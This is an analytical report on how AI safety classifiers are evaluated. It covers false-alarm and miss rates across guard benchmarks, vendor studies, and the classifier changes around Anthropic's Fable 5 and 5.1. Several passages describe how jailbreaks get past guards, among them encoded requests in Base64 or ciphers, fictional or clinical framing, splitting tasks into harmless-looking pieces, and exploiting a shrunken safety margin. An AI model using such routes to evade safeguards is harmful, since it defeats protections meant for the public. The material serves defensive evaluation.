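| FPR much higher than FNR | ShieldGemma (2B and 9B), Llama Guard 2 |
| FNR much higher than FPR | Llama Guard 1, Llama Guard 3 (8B), Llama Guard 4, WildGuard, NemotronGuard, gpt-oss-safeguard |
| Balanced, prompts | PolyGuard-8B: FNR 9.6%, FPR 9.1% |
| Balanced, reasoning | YuFeng-XGuard-8B: FNR 13.7%, FPR 15.8% |
| Balanced, replies | YuFeng-XGuard-8B: FNR 10.6%, FPR 14.8% |

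(PolyGuard is a guard from Carnegie Mellon University and Ai2, a research institute. It has no connection with the Poly-Guard benchmark.)

The two balanced guards show that a guard can have a low FNR without a high FPR. PolyGuard-8B misclassifies fewer than one in ten harmful prompts and fewer than one in ten harmless ones. But the harmless prompts are everyday conversations, so its FPR doesn't show how often it would flag harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones.

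Several guards err in opposite directions on the two benchmarks. WildGuard looks over-cautious in Poly-Guard, where it flagged 38% of the harmless Instagram posts and missed 15% of the harmful ones, but too lenient in TRACE. Much of this difference probably comes from the harmless text, since a harmful post rewritten to be harmless is far more likely than an everyday chat prompt to trigger a guard. That can't explain Llama Guard 2 and ShieldGemma, which flagged almost none of the harmless look-alikes in Poly-Guard but many of the everyday prompts in TRACE. With an F1 of 70 on TRACE prompts, Llama Guard 2 could have an FPR above its FNR only if the FPR was over 30%, compared with 3.4% on the Instagram posts.

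ShieldGemma 2B's result is even stranger. Its F1 on the TRACE prompts was 49, while a guard that flagged half of the prompts at random would score slightly above 50. If its FPR was higher than its FNR, it must have flagged harmless prompts more often than harmful ones. This may be due as much to the instructions each team gave the guard, or to how they read its output, as to the guard itself. Error rates in these comparisons apply to a guard in one particular set-up.

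The TRACE results also show how over-flagging can look like good detection. In some attacks the harmful request is encoded, for example in Base64 or a Caesar cipher, and most guards can't read it. On these encoded prompts, WildGuard's F1 was zero and PolyGuard-8B's was 5, although both did well on prompts overall. Llama Guard 2 and ShieldGemma scored 47, which was among the better results. The two sizes of ShieldGemma had identical scores on encoded prompts, reasoning and replies, in both languages, which is what would happen if both flagged everything.

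### Chatbots as guards

Kumar and colleagues tested 22 guard systems or settings. Five were open-source guards and five were commercial services. The other 12 came from using four chatbots as guards with three prompts each: a short one, a detailed one, and one that asks for step-by-step reasoning. They looked for false alarms on five sets of mostly harmless prompts and for misses on five sets of attacks.

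Their results are weighted F1 scores, one per test set, but we can calculate error rates from them for sets with a single label. If all prompts in a set are harmless and a guard flags a share $f$ of them, then

$$F1 = \frac{2(1-f)}{2-f} \qquad \text{so} \qquad f = \frac{2-2\,F1}{2-F1}$$

If all prompts are harmful, recall is $F1/(2-F1)$, as in the calculation for Qwen3Guard. The table uses this formula for PHTest (harmless prompts that look harmful), Awesome ChatGPT Prompts (public prompts that mostly ask a chatbot to act as a character or professional) and SAGE (harmful requests). This assumes that the first two sets are entirely harmless and the third entirely harmful, as their descriptions suggest.

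| System | PHTest prompts flagged | Role-play prompts flagged | SAGE prompts caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azure Content Safety | 0% | 1% | 1% |
| Llama Guard | 6% | 5% | 81% |
| Bedrock Guardrails | 12% | 94% | 86% |
| Enkrypt AI | 15% | 1% | 82% |
| GPT-4o, short prompt | 5% | 1% | 89% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, short prompt | 7% | 0% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, reasoning prompt | 30% | 5% | 97% |

Azure's filter has the lowest false positive rate in the study but misses nearly every harmful SAGE request, so a buyer who looked only at false alarms would choose it. With a prompt that asks for reasoning, Gemini catches 11 percentage points more of the harmful requests but flags four times as many of the harmless look-alikes. The trade-off is much smaller for GPT-4o, where a detailed prompt raises recall on SAGE from 89% to 95% and the share of PHTest prompts flagged from 5% to 7%.

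Kumar and colleagues take their results as support for their hypothesis that safety always reduces usability. The two error rates alone don't show this trade-off across products, since GPT-4o with the short prompt beats Llama Guard, Bedrock and Enkrypt AI on both PHTest and SAGE. The trade-off appears in waiting time, which they also count as a loss of usability. GPT-4o took about a second per prompt, about 20 times as long as Enkrypt AI's service.

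The researchers work for Enkrypt AI and describe its service as one of the balanced options. The service did very well on a collection of advanced jailbreaks and on long jailbreak prompts, where its F1 was 1.00 against 0.46 for GPT-4o. On PHTest and SAGE, though, Bedrock does better on both kinds of error. The researchers put together the long-prompt and advanced-jailbreak sets themselves, so an independent test would be stronger evidence than these two results.

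The role-play column matters most for framed requests. Bedrock flagged about 94% of the role-play prompts but only about 4% of No Robots, another set of everyday requests, probably because the settings tested include a filter for jailbreaks, which often begin by assigning the model a character. Enkrypt AI's open detector flagged about 55% of the role-play prompts.

### Jailbreak detectors and a combined score

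A guard can also perform badly on both kinds of error for the same reason. In early 2025, the French AI safety organization CeSIA tested five specialized products, including Meta's Prompt Guard and ProtectAI's LLM Guard, alongside general chatbots that it simply asked to classify each prompt as harmful or benign. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* reports the results. The test set, BELLS, has 990 directly worded prompts, divided equally between benign, borderline and harmful, and more than 5,000 versions of them that use three families of jailbreak.

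Some of the specialized products flagged anything in a familiar jailbreak template, even a request for a hot chocolate recipe, and missed harmful questions asked in plain words. LLM Guard and Prompt Guard caught none of the direct questions in some of the most dangerous categories, such as malware and chemical or biological weapons. LLM Guard also caught none of the prompts written in Base64 or hexadecimal. The chatbots did better overall, but no system caught more than 80% of the harmful prompts in every category.

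CeSIA says some vendors may train their products to flag little because false alarms are worse for them than misses. It calls this part of the problem but gives no evidence about how any vendor tuned its product. A simpler explanation for the misses by Prompt Guard and LLM Guard is that they look mainly for jailbreaks and injected instructions, not for harmful topics. CeSIA includes them on the grounds that a company deploying one filter needs it to handle every kind of misuse. That is a fair test of how useful the filters are, but the misses don't show that anyone tuned them to flag less.

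To rank the systems, CeSIA combines both errors into one number. With $r_a$ for recall on jailbreak versions of harmful prompts, $r_d$ for recall on direct ones and $f$ for the FPR on direct benign prompts, the weights amount to

$$\text{BELLS score} = 0.25\,r_a + 0.25\,r_d + 0.5\,(1-f)$$

A system that flags nothing and a system that flags everything both score 0.5, so the formula doesn't reward either extreme. But benign requests inside jailbreaks don't count toward the score, because CeSIA considers them ambiguous. A filter that flagged every jailbreak template and nothing else, a shortcut that CeSIA criticizes, would therefore score 0.75 while blocking every request for a hot chocolate recipe in such a template.

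CeSIA also tried a vote among GPT-4o, Grok-2 and Gemini 2.5. On 100 prompts, the vote caught 94% of the harmful ones, compared with 90% for the best single model, and only GPT-4o had a lower FPR. This is another small improvement on one error without much loss on the other, but with so few prompts the gain could be chance.

### What differences between products can't show

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of tuning a guard to flag less, because the guards, like those in Karne's tests, also differ in policy, training data and underlying model. Even the strong correlation in Poly-Guard can be explained without tuning. Each harmless text there keeps most of the words of a harmful one, so a guard that reacts to vocabulary will flag both or neither. Guards that react to more words will then have higher recall and a higher FPR, whether or not their developers tried to reduce false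 alarms.

Labels are a further difficulty with text framed as satire or fiction. Poly-Guard labels a harmful post harmless after a model has rewritten it as satire. The label is based on the instruction the model received, so flagging a rewrite that is still harmful would count as a false alarm. One TRACE item is comic fiction with crude sexual themes. The annotating models labeled it unsafe, so gpt-oss-safeguard missed it by passing it as harmless humor. The researchers attribute this to the guard's weakness against harmful content in creative writing, but a publisher of adult comedy might agree with the guard. Becoming more tolerant of comic or satirical framing could therefore raise a guard's score on Poly-Guard and lower it on TRACE.

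## What AI companies report after making their filters flag less

Researchers can test a guard on prompts they have collected, but only the company that runs a chatbot sees what its users send. Outsiders therefore depend on the company's figures to learn what happened after it made a filter flag less. For example, in the summer of 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with unusually broad classifiers, tightened the cybersecurity classifier, then loosened the biology safeguards and later the cybersecurity ones, publishing a figure at each step. These announcements come from one company, so they may not be typical of the industry.

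### A launch with broad classifiers

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9. It uses the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards and is available only to a small group of vetted partners. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), higher-risk requests to Fable 5 go to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic calls this a fallback and notifies the user when it happens. A false alarm therefore usually leads to a weaker answer rather than a refusal, while a missed harmful request gets Fable 5's help instead of Opus 4.8's.

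Earlier Claude models blocked only a narrow set of requests related to biological weapons. In its launch post, Anthropic said it was no longer certain that this was enough, because well-resourced groups might seek help with dangerous research and newer models can do more of the scientific work. It therefore had Fable 5 fall back on most biology and chemistry requests, accepting that many would be harmless.

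Anthropic also reported early data showing that more than 95% of sessions involved no fallback. The figure comes from real use, but it isn't a false positive rate, because it includes sessions that never touched on biology or security, and the classifiers flagged some of the remaining sessions correctly. If 4% of sessions included a biology question and the classifier stopped all of them, 96% of sessions would still have no fallback.

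Anthropic published more about harmful requests in cybersecurity. Its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 describes a two-stage filter modeled on the company's earlier "constitutional" classifiers, which learn from a written set of rules. A probe reads the model's activations on all traffic and passes suspicious conversations to a separate language model. The filter then combines the outputs of both to decide whether to block. The card also includes results from several tests.

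| Tester | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 410 attempts at ExploitBench, which asks a model to attack Chrome's JavaScript engine | 407 flagged, after 27 turns on average |
| Unnamed outside partner | Single harmful requests, with and without 30 public jailbreaks | None answered |
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Up to 400 turns on each short task, with restarts after a block | 5% of tasks completed |
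| UK AI Security Institute | Manual and automated jailbreaking | Single requests answered within hours; some multi-step attacks after about two more days |
| Public bug bounty | About 100,000 attempts | Two jailbreaks, each for one task |
| Trajectory Labs | Five days adapting a jailbreak built for an earlier version of the safeguards | One Firefox vulnerability exploited |

The ExploitBench result amounts to 99% recall per attempt. An attempt could last up to 300 turns, and the classifier took an average of 27 turns to flag it, so recall per turn would be much lower. Catching an attack late may still stop it, because a working exploit takes many steps. But the 99% doesn't measure how much help an attacker would get before the flag.

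The unnamed partner and the UK institute both tested the final launch version with single harmful requests. None of the known jailbreaks the partner tried worked, but the institute's specialists wrote a new one within a few hours that did. A low miss rate on known jailbreaks is therefore weak evidence that a filter will stop attackers who write their own.

The automated attacker's 5% isn't a miss rate for requests either, because it counts completed tasks. The attacker could split a task into harmless-looking pieces and had to get enough of them past the classifier to complete it. The same attacker completed 57% of the tasks on Opus 4.8 and 73% on Opus 4.7, both with their ordinary safeguards. Fable 5's classifiers clearly made attacks harder, although Anthropic calls some of the tasks simple and dual-use, meaning they have both legitimate and harmful purposes.

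The bug bounty tested Opus 4.8 with classifiers similar to Fable 5's. Participants couldn't automate their attacks through the API or rewind a conversation after a block, so the two successes underestimate what a determined attacker could do. In a separate private bounty on Fable 5 itself, none of the 2,000 submissions succeeded. The launch post gives red-team results for cybersecurity but none for biology, which had the broadest filter.

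### Complaints and an outside count

Users began to complain within hours. Much of the criticism was about a different safeguard, which covertly weakened Fable 5's answers to requests about building advanced AI systems. Anthropic had estimated that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that the company apologized the next day and decided to make the safeguard visible. A spokesperson added that users might see more false positives as the company refined its classifiers to respond to new threats.

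The spokesperson linked the false alarms to refining the classifiers rather than to making safeguards visible. Showing a notice doesn't change which requests a classifier flags, but it lets users recognize and report false alarms, so complaints could rise even if the false positive rate stayed the same.

Other complaints concerned harmless science. According to ilSoftware.it's *Claude Fable 5* (2026), the immunologist Derya Unutmaz said that standard cancer terminology was enough to trigger the safeguards. AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who had joined Anthropic the month before, praised the model but said its safeguards were triggered a little too easily. Such complaints identify harmless requests that trigger a classifier, but they can't show how often this happens.

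*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, an undated page with no named author, describes a small outside test of Fable 5 on 120 multiple-choice questions, 15 in each of eight subjects, from MMLU, a widely used collection of exam questions. Fable 5 blocked all 15 questions on high-school biology, 11 on virology, 9 on college chemistry and 8 on college medicine. It blocked none of the 60 on mathematics, philosophy, econometrics and computer security. One blocked question was about natural selection in giraffes. Opus 4.8 answered all 120, so the blocks came from Fable 5's safeguards rather than from the questions or the test software.

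The tester gives an overall false positive rate of 36%, but that number depends on the choice of subjects, and the rate was 72% in the four subjects with any blocks. The tester also stresses that the classifier blocked high-school biology more often than virology, but with 15 questions in each subject the difference could be chance. The finding that it blocked ordinary coursework is much better supported, and it fits what Anthropic later wrote about the launch. The test can't measure misses because every question was harmless.

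### A stricter cybersecurity classifier

On June 12, the US government placed export controls on both models, and Anthropic suspended access for everyone. The government had learned that Amazon researchers had gotten past Fable 5's safeguards by prompting the model to find software vulnerabilities. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on June 30 as the controls ended, that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities and write the same code, but it still trained a new classifier.

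The new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic acknowledges that the classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but doesn't say how much more often. The 99% figure covers one technique that the company trained the classifier to block, so it doesn't measure recall on other attacks.

According to the same post, Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through. It calls this a safety margin, and it made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. The margin also protects against weak jailbreaks. A jailbreak that only slightly misleads the classifier lets through requests from the margin, which are unlikely to be harmful, while dangerous requests remain blocked.

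This suggests a risk in loosening the safeguards later. If Anthropic shrinks the margin without making the classifier better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, a less effective disguise would be enough to get a dangerous request through, and the classifier would miss more of them. A fictional or professional frame could work as a disguise.

### The biology update of August 7

Anthropic says in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that it deliberately launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. It then rewrote the classifier's constitution, the written rules that separate allowed from blocked content, and described harmless uses in detail. It asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, created new training data from the revised rules, and retrained the classifier. In its own testing, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% across its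 products.

Anthropic says users should see far fewer fallbacks to a weaker model on educational biology questions and everyday health questions, such as interpreting lab results and understanding symptoms. It says healthcare professionals should also get more help with clinical tasks. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model, now Opus 5, so the company doesn't consider Fable 5 usable for professional biology research.

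Anthropic's only statement about missed harm is that it verified that the new classifier "would still generally trigger" for harmful content and dual-use research. The main text of the announcement gives no recall, miss rate or red-team result. It includes a diagram in which the classifier's boundary moves past harmless requests and stops before the dual-use and harmful ones, but the diagram illustrates the company's aim rather than measured results.

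The 85% figure doesn't show how many harmful requests the new classifier misses, because it counts all biology fallbacks, including correct ones. Suppose the old classifier produced 10,000 fallbacks, 100 of them for harmful requests. An 85% cut would leave 1,500 fallbacks, whether those included all 100 harmful requests or none of them.

If the new classifier catches everything harmful or dual-use that the old one caught, and the traffic is the same, the figure implies that such requests made up at most 15% of the old fallbacks and that the other 85% or more were false alarms. A filter that blocks questions about giraffes could easily have a false alarm rate that high. But this calculation assumes that recall held up, so it isn't evidence that recall did.

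Any loss may have been small. The old classifier flagged nearly everything in biology, and filters that flag far too much can often drop many false alarms with only a modest loss of recall. According to the June system card, Fable 5 also has Anthropic's standard classifiers against harmful chemical and biological use, alongside the new, broader ones. The August announcement doesn't mention any change to the standard classifiers. If they still run, a request that plainly concerns a weapon would have to pass them too.

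The concern about missing harmful requests is greater for those that look like coursework or clinical work, because the update aims to allow more of both. Anthropic warns that sophisticated actors can make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research. It says it built its new training data from the revised rules, but doesn't say whether the data includes harmful requests in educational or clinical wording. Karne's results suggest that including them would limit the loss in detection.

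Anthropic could measure this directly by running the old and new classifiers on the same harmful biology requests, each in plain, educational and clinical wording, and comparing how many each classifier flags. It already runs a similar test in cybersecurity, where its automated attacker tries the same tasks against several models. Without such a comparison, nobody outside the company can tell whether recall fell, stayed the same or rose.

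Anthropic also gives verified professionals access to models with looser biology safeguards through its Life Sciences Verification Program. Checking who is asking provides information that a classifier can't get from the request. Verification reduces the risk from looser safeguards but doesn't eliminate it, because a verified researcher may still misuse the model.

### Fewer flags in Fable 5.1

Anthropic released Fable 5.1, a more capable successor to Fable 5, on September 1. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) says the new model has the same biology safeguards as Fable 5. Its cybersecurity safeguards produce fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch, but they still trigger more readily than Opus 5's. Anthropic kept a wide safety margin because the new model is better at cyberattacks, and it reports no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak.

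Anthropic reports in *Made with Fable 5.1* that cybersecurity false positives fell by 60%, partly because the model may now look for vulnerabilities in software, though not write exploits for them. The system card limits this to source code. Fable 5.1 still blocks searches for vulnerabilities in compiled programs, which Anthropic considers a more common method of attack.

This change makes the 60% hard to compare with a drop in errors under a fixed policy. In June, Anthropic described vulnerability searches as ambiguous requests that its classifiers blocked on purpose. Flagging a defender's request that Fable 5 check source code for vulnerabilities would have been correct then, but would be a false positive under the September policy. If an attacker makes the same request and gets an answer, that answer doesn't count as a miss, because the new policy allows it. Recall measured against the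 new policy could therefore stay the same while attackers get more help.

That extra help may matter little, since Opus 5 already allows searches in source code, and Anthropic found that weaker models could identify the vulnerabilities in the Amazon report. Allowing it is still a different kind of change from teaching a classifier to make fewer mistakes, and Anthropic doesn't say in the announcement how much of the 60% came from each.

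The baseline for the 60% reduction is also unclear. The system card compares Fable 5.1 with Fable 5 at launch, while the announcement says only that there are fewer false positives "than before". Between the two releases, Anthropic introduced the stricter classifier that flagged more routine coding. If the 60% is measured from that classifier, some of the improvement only reverses the June increase in false positives.

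News reports can make these figures even harder to interpret. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that medical and biology questions would trigger 85% fewer interventions, and that some users could see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. Because Fable 5.1 kept Fable 5's biology safeguards, the 85% figure almost certainly repeats the August reduction rather than describing a further one. The 60% figure doesn't measure the change in false positives alone, because interventions include correct flags.

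Axios also quoted Joseph Perla, founder of a company that routes requests between AI models, who said the interventions were one reason his users wanted to rely less on Claude. Reducing them therefore had commercial value for Anthropic, regardless of the effect on recall.

### What an operator can and cannot count

An operator has much better evidence about false alarms than any benchmark offers. It can count every flag on real requests, see which subjects trigger the most, and check whether a change helps the people who complained. A popular chatbot may receive more harmless questions every second than XSTest contains. Anthropic could see that its biology filter needed fixing first because it knew what its users were asking.

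Misses are harder to count because a harmful request that gets past the classifier looks like ordinary use in the logs. An operator can have people or a stronger model review a sample of unflagged requests, but harmful ones are rare, so the sample may contain none. If reviewers read 10,000 randomly chosen unflagged requests and find nothing harmful, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000 at 95% confidence. On a service with a million unflagged requests a day, that would mean up to about 300 misses a day. Reviewers can also overlook a harmful aim for the same reason the classifier did, especially if the request reads like a student's question.

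Red-teaming avoids the problem that harmful requests are rare, because every attack is harmful by design. But it measures how much effort it takes to get past a filter, not what share of harmful requests in real traffic get past it. Most people who send harmful requests probably don't spend five days adapting a jailbreak, and some may only mention a class assignment.

An operator's ability to find missed requests afterward also depends on what data it keeps. With Fable 5, Anthropic began storing all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days. It said this would help it find new attacks, including those spread over many requests, and reduce false positives. For Fable 5.1, it is letting eligible business customers use the model with no data retention until a new system can keep the records in storage the customer controls. Until then, Anthropic's classifiers can still act while those customers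 use the model, but the company will have no stored conversations from them to search for missed requests.

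## Why the two error rates are seldom published together

An operator can't count missed requests in live traffic without labels. But anyone who runs a guard on a labeled test set has the counts of true and false positives and negatives, and can report the false positive rate and recall together without further testing. Guard developers publish enough papers and model cards for readers to check how often they report both.

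The table below covers twelve such documents from 2025 and 2026. It is a small sample chosen by hand, so it shows which practices exist, not how common they are. One is Meta's card for Llama Guard 4, which NVIDIA hosts. Three describe guards that check the actions of AI agents: *DreamGuard* (2026), *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (2026) and *Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety* (2026). Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026), in *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol*, audited their own defense, CASCADE, which looks for injected instructions in text that reaches a model through its tools. (The Model Context Protocol, or MCP, is a standard for connecting models to tools.)

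| Document | FPR | Recall or FNR | Both at one fixed threshold | Both on framed requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* | No | Plotted for four test sets | No | No |
| Llama Guard 4 card, NVIDIA copy | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Zaratiana and colleagues, GLiGuard | No | No | No | No |
| *YuFeng-XGuard* | No | In two tests of custom policies | No | No |
| Wang and Li, OpenGuardrails | No | No | No | No |
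| *Reasoning Shield* | No | Yes | No | No |
| *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| *DreamGuard* | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* | Yes, in an appendix | Yes, in an appendix | Yes | No |
| *Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety* | No | Yes | No | No |
| Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş, CASCADE | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Karne, retrained guards | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

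Half of the documents report both error rates, so "seldom" is too strong for guards in general. It is much more accurate for the general-purpose chat guards, most of which are published without a false positive rate, and for framed requests, where only Karne reports both rates.

Meta's model card is the main exception among the chat guards, since it gives both rates. On English replies from an in-house test set, Llama Guard 4 catches 69% of the harmful ones and flags 11% of the harmless ones. Its recall is 4 points higher than Llama Guard 3's, and its false positive rate is 3 points lower. But in Poly-Guard's tests on Instagram posts, the false positive rate more than doubled from Llama Guard 3 to Llama Guard 4, so rates from a private test set still need an outside check.

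Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş checked six published defenses for MCP and found a usable false-positive rate (FPR) for three. The false-positive figures published for a fourth are for its developers' attack software rather than the defense, and the other two have none. Even the usable rates are hard to compare. One defense has an FPR of 0.9% at its highlighted threshold, where it catches 91.2% of attacks, but its FPR ranges from 0.5% to 38.9% across the thresholds tested. Another has an FPR of 2.35% to 29.41%, depending on the model behind it. The third defense's developers mistakenly published the share of harmless requests it let through, 91% to 97%, under a false-positive heading, and later corrected the error.

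### Scores that hide the operating point

Most guard papers lead with F1, which changes with the share of harmful items in the test set. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* reports the FPR and FNR with each F1 score, which shows how misleading F1 can be. On a test set called Robust-clean, the largest Qwen3Guard model flags 3% of the harmless items and misses 8% of the harmful ones, for an F1 of 0.80. On Robust-in, both error rates are worse, at 5% and 15%, but F1 rises to 0.89. These figures imply that roughly 7% of the items in Robust-clean are harmful, compared with 45% of those in Robust-in.

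F1 can also obscure the result that matters most for tuning, which is how much recall a guard loses when it flags less. *YuFeng-XGuard* reports that Qwen3Guard's F1 is 85.9 in strict mode and 68.5 in loose mode on S-Eval's attack prompts, which wrap harmful requests in jailbreaks and other disguises. If the set contains only harmful prompts, as it seems to in HiveTraceGuard-Pro's tests, counting the middle label as safe would lower recall by 23 points, from 75% to 52%. To see that drop, a reader has to find both F1 scores in a long table and convert them to recall.

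The same conversion matters for any test set with no harmless items, because F1 is then higher than recall (unless recall is 0% or 100%). Zaratiana and colleagues list an F1 of 57.3 for the largest ShieldGemma on HarmBench prompts, which corresponds to a recall of 40%.

AUROC also doesn't show the error rates at any particular threshold. *BioFirewall* (2026) describes a gate for screening genetic sequences that has an AUROC of 0.988. It catches 72% of hazardous records at a 1% FPR and 99.8% at a 38% FPR. *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) recounts a similar problem in privacy research. Attacks meant to reveal whether a record was in a model's training data looked strong on average accuracy but identified nobody at realistic thresholds, so researchers began to report the true positive rate at very low FPRs, such as 0.1%. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) points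 out that when most records are harmless, a predictor can have high accuracy and still miss much of the risk.

Guard developers still lead with F1 despite these well-known flaws, probably largely because it lets them compare results. The Qwen team followed the evaluation settings of the WildGuard paper, and Zaratiana and colleagues followed its scoring protocol. Wang and Li in turn followed Qwen3Guard's. A developer who keeps the same metric can reuse older scores for rival guards instead of running them again.

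Wang and Li appear to have copied their English scores for other guards from the Qwen team. The scores match to the decimal, including an 85.6 for the four-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard in strict mode on WildGuardTest. A later table in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* gives 88.4 for the same guard, so the 85.6 looks like an error that Wang and Li copied. To print false positive rates, they would have had to run every rival guard themselves.

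### Test sets, labels and missing scores

Many test sets can't yield both rates because all of their items have the same label. HiveTraceGuard-Pro's English and Russian injection sets contain only attacks, so they give recall alone, and over-refusal benchmarks mostly give the FPR alone. Developers can combine two such sets, but the results may not be informative. *SRD-GUARD* (2026) describes a defense that rewrites a request and has several models score it, tested on 300 harmful prompts from AdvBench and 300 harmless ones from the hard part of OR-Bench. A defense could do well on this test by learning to tell AdvBench's blunt commands from OR-Bench's careful questions.

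CASCADE's test data had a similar flaw within a single set. About two thirds of its 5,000 records are texts inside one of five fixed wrappers. The wrapper alone reveals whether a record is an attack, which made the defense look better on both measures. When Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş compared the same texts with and without wrappers, wrapping lowered the FPR from 21.2% to 3.2% and raised recall from 86% to 98%.

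Raters also disagree about framed requests. The Qwen team found that test sets conflict more over prompts than over replies. The team thinks this is because some benchmark designers let borderline prompts through, expecting the model to reply safely, while others want to stop them early. Flagging a novelist's question about poison would then be a false alarm on one test set and a correct flag on another. Zaratiana and colleagues defend GLiGuard's flag on "How much is a fatal dose?", which a benchmark labels safe, though a pharmacist would probably agree with the benchmark.

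Doubtful labels are a good reason to publish the labeling policy with the results, but they don't justify reporting F1 instead of the two error rates, because F1 depends on the same labels.

Misses are hard to find in live traffic, which helps explain why the company announcements in the previous section gave figures for false alarms and almost none for misses. It can't explain the gap in research papers, which omit the FPR more often than the miss rate.

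Some guards output a verdict without a score. NVIDIA's *meta / llama-guard-4-12b* lists only a text verdict and harm categories as Llama Guard 4's output. One verdict per item is still enough to calculate one pair of error rates, and Meta published both rates for this guard.

Two further explanations, both inferred, concern motive. Publishing misses might help attackers. They could learn from a breakdown by framing which disguise works best, but they would learn little from a single recall figure, and anyone can already run an open guard and look for its weak spots. Publishing misses might also hurt sales. Customers notice false alarms within days and may never notice a miss. A vendor who admits to missing 31% of harmful replies would also look bad beside a rival who prints only an F1 of 88, even if the rival's guard misses just as many.

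### Which harmful requests to count

Recall is a share of harmful requests, so it depends on which requests the tester includes. Counting all of them measures the guard by itself. Counting only those that the protected model would answer measures what the guard adds, because the model refuses the rest anyway. A tester can also count how many harmful answers reach the user. If the unguarded model answers a share $a$ of harmful requests and the guard has recall $r_a$ on those, then

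$$\text{share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer} = a\,(1 - r_a)$$

In Karne's test of indirect requests to Gemma, Qwen3Guard missed 60% of all the requests and 74% of those that Gemma answers. Gemma answers 53% of the requests, so about 39% of all the requests would get past both models. The 60%, 74% and 39% figures come from the same verdicts at the same threshold, and a developer could truthfully use any of them as the headline figure.

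The share of all harmful requests that a guard catches is the easiest measure to compare between guards, because it doesn't depend on the protected model, and a vendor usually doesn't know which model a customer will run. But it counts catching a blunt request that almost any chatbot would refuse as much as catching any other.

Counting only the harmful requests that the protected model answers fixes that problem, but the result then changes whenever the model does. Some test sets would also leave almost nothing to count. Mishra and colleagues found that safety-trained models answer almost none of the requests in AdvBench and JailbreakBench, although the small model in the Jev tests answered two thirds of AdvBench. A sensible report would name the protected model and give recall on all harmful requests first, then recall on the answered ones.

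Testers who count only refusals can make a worse mistake, which is to credit the guard with refusals that came from the model. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, measured how often this happens. When their guard blocked a request, the test software returned a fixed refusal text, so they could count the guard's blocks separately from the model's own refusals:

$$\text{guard's share} = \frac{\text{guard blocks}}{\text{guard blocks} + \text{model refusals}}$$

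One study kept the guard (WildGuard) and the two protected models the same and varied only what the guard could read. WildGuard flagged 0% of harmful requests when they were inside images, which it can't read. It flagged 41% to 45% when it read the disguised text an attacker would send, and 99% when the tester gave it the plain request behind the disguise, which no guard in service would see. An ordinary results table would describe all three settings the same way.

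The same effect can hide how much protection a developer loses by loosening a guard. In one comparison, a system with an image-reading guard refused all 100 harmful requests, 99 of which the guard had blocked. A system with a text-only guard refused 91, although its guard had blocked none. Judging by those figures, a developer could loosen the first guard until it did nothing and see total refusals fall by only nine.

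The loss would be obvious with a less cautious model. Pixtral, an open model, gave harmful answers to 60% of the image requests with no guard, 2% with the image-reading guard, and about 60% with either of two text-only guards. Comparing guarded and unguarded runs in this way shows how much harm a guard prevents. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the guard's share of refusals does not measure this.

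The text-only guards also flagged none of the harmless images, so their false positive rate on images was 0%. A reader who saw only that number could think the guards worked perfectly.

### Whether practice is improving

Several recent benchmarks, including Poly-Guard and *TRACE*, do publish both rates. *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, an undated comparison that Artificial Analysis made with NVIDIA, covers 7,232 prompts from three test sets. It plots each guard's recall against its specificity, the share of safe content it allows, and readers can view each test set separately. It also notes that there is no common standard for evaluating guards.

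In the sample above, one of the four documents from 2025 reports both rates, compared with five of the eight from 2026. That is encouraging, but the sample is too small to establish a trend. F1 also remains the headline metric. Artificial Analysis ranks guards by F1 averaged over its three sets, even though the share of harmful prompts is about 7% in one set and 44% in another. TRACE's developers call F1 a reliable indicator of whether a guard's judgments are correct.

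Publishing both rates doesn't help much if readers can't tell what counts as a flag. CASCADE can allow a text, block it or refer it to a person. Without its optional review model, its false positive rate is 11.70% if referrals count as flags and 1.51% if only blocks do. It refers 68.5% of all traffic to a person, but someone who read only the lower figure would expect it to rarely interrupt anyone.

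### A minimum report

A developer who tunes a guard to flag less could answer most of these questions by publishing four rates measured before the change and the same four after it.

| Test items | Rate | Items needed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary harmless requests | FPR | About 9,500, to measure a rate of 1% to within 0.2 points |
| Harmless requests that look harmful, including framed ones | FPR | About 400, to measure any rate to within 5 points |
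| Plainly worded harmful requests | Recall | About 400 |
| Framed harmful requests | Recall | About 400 |

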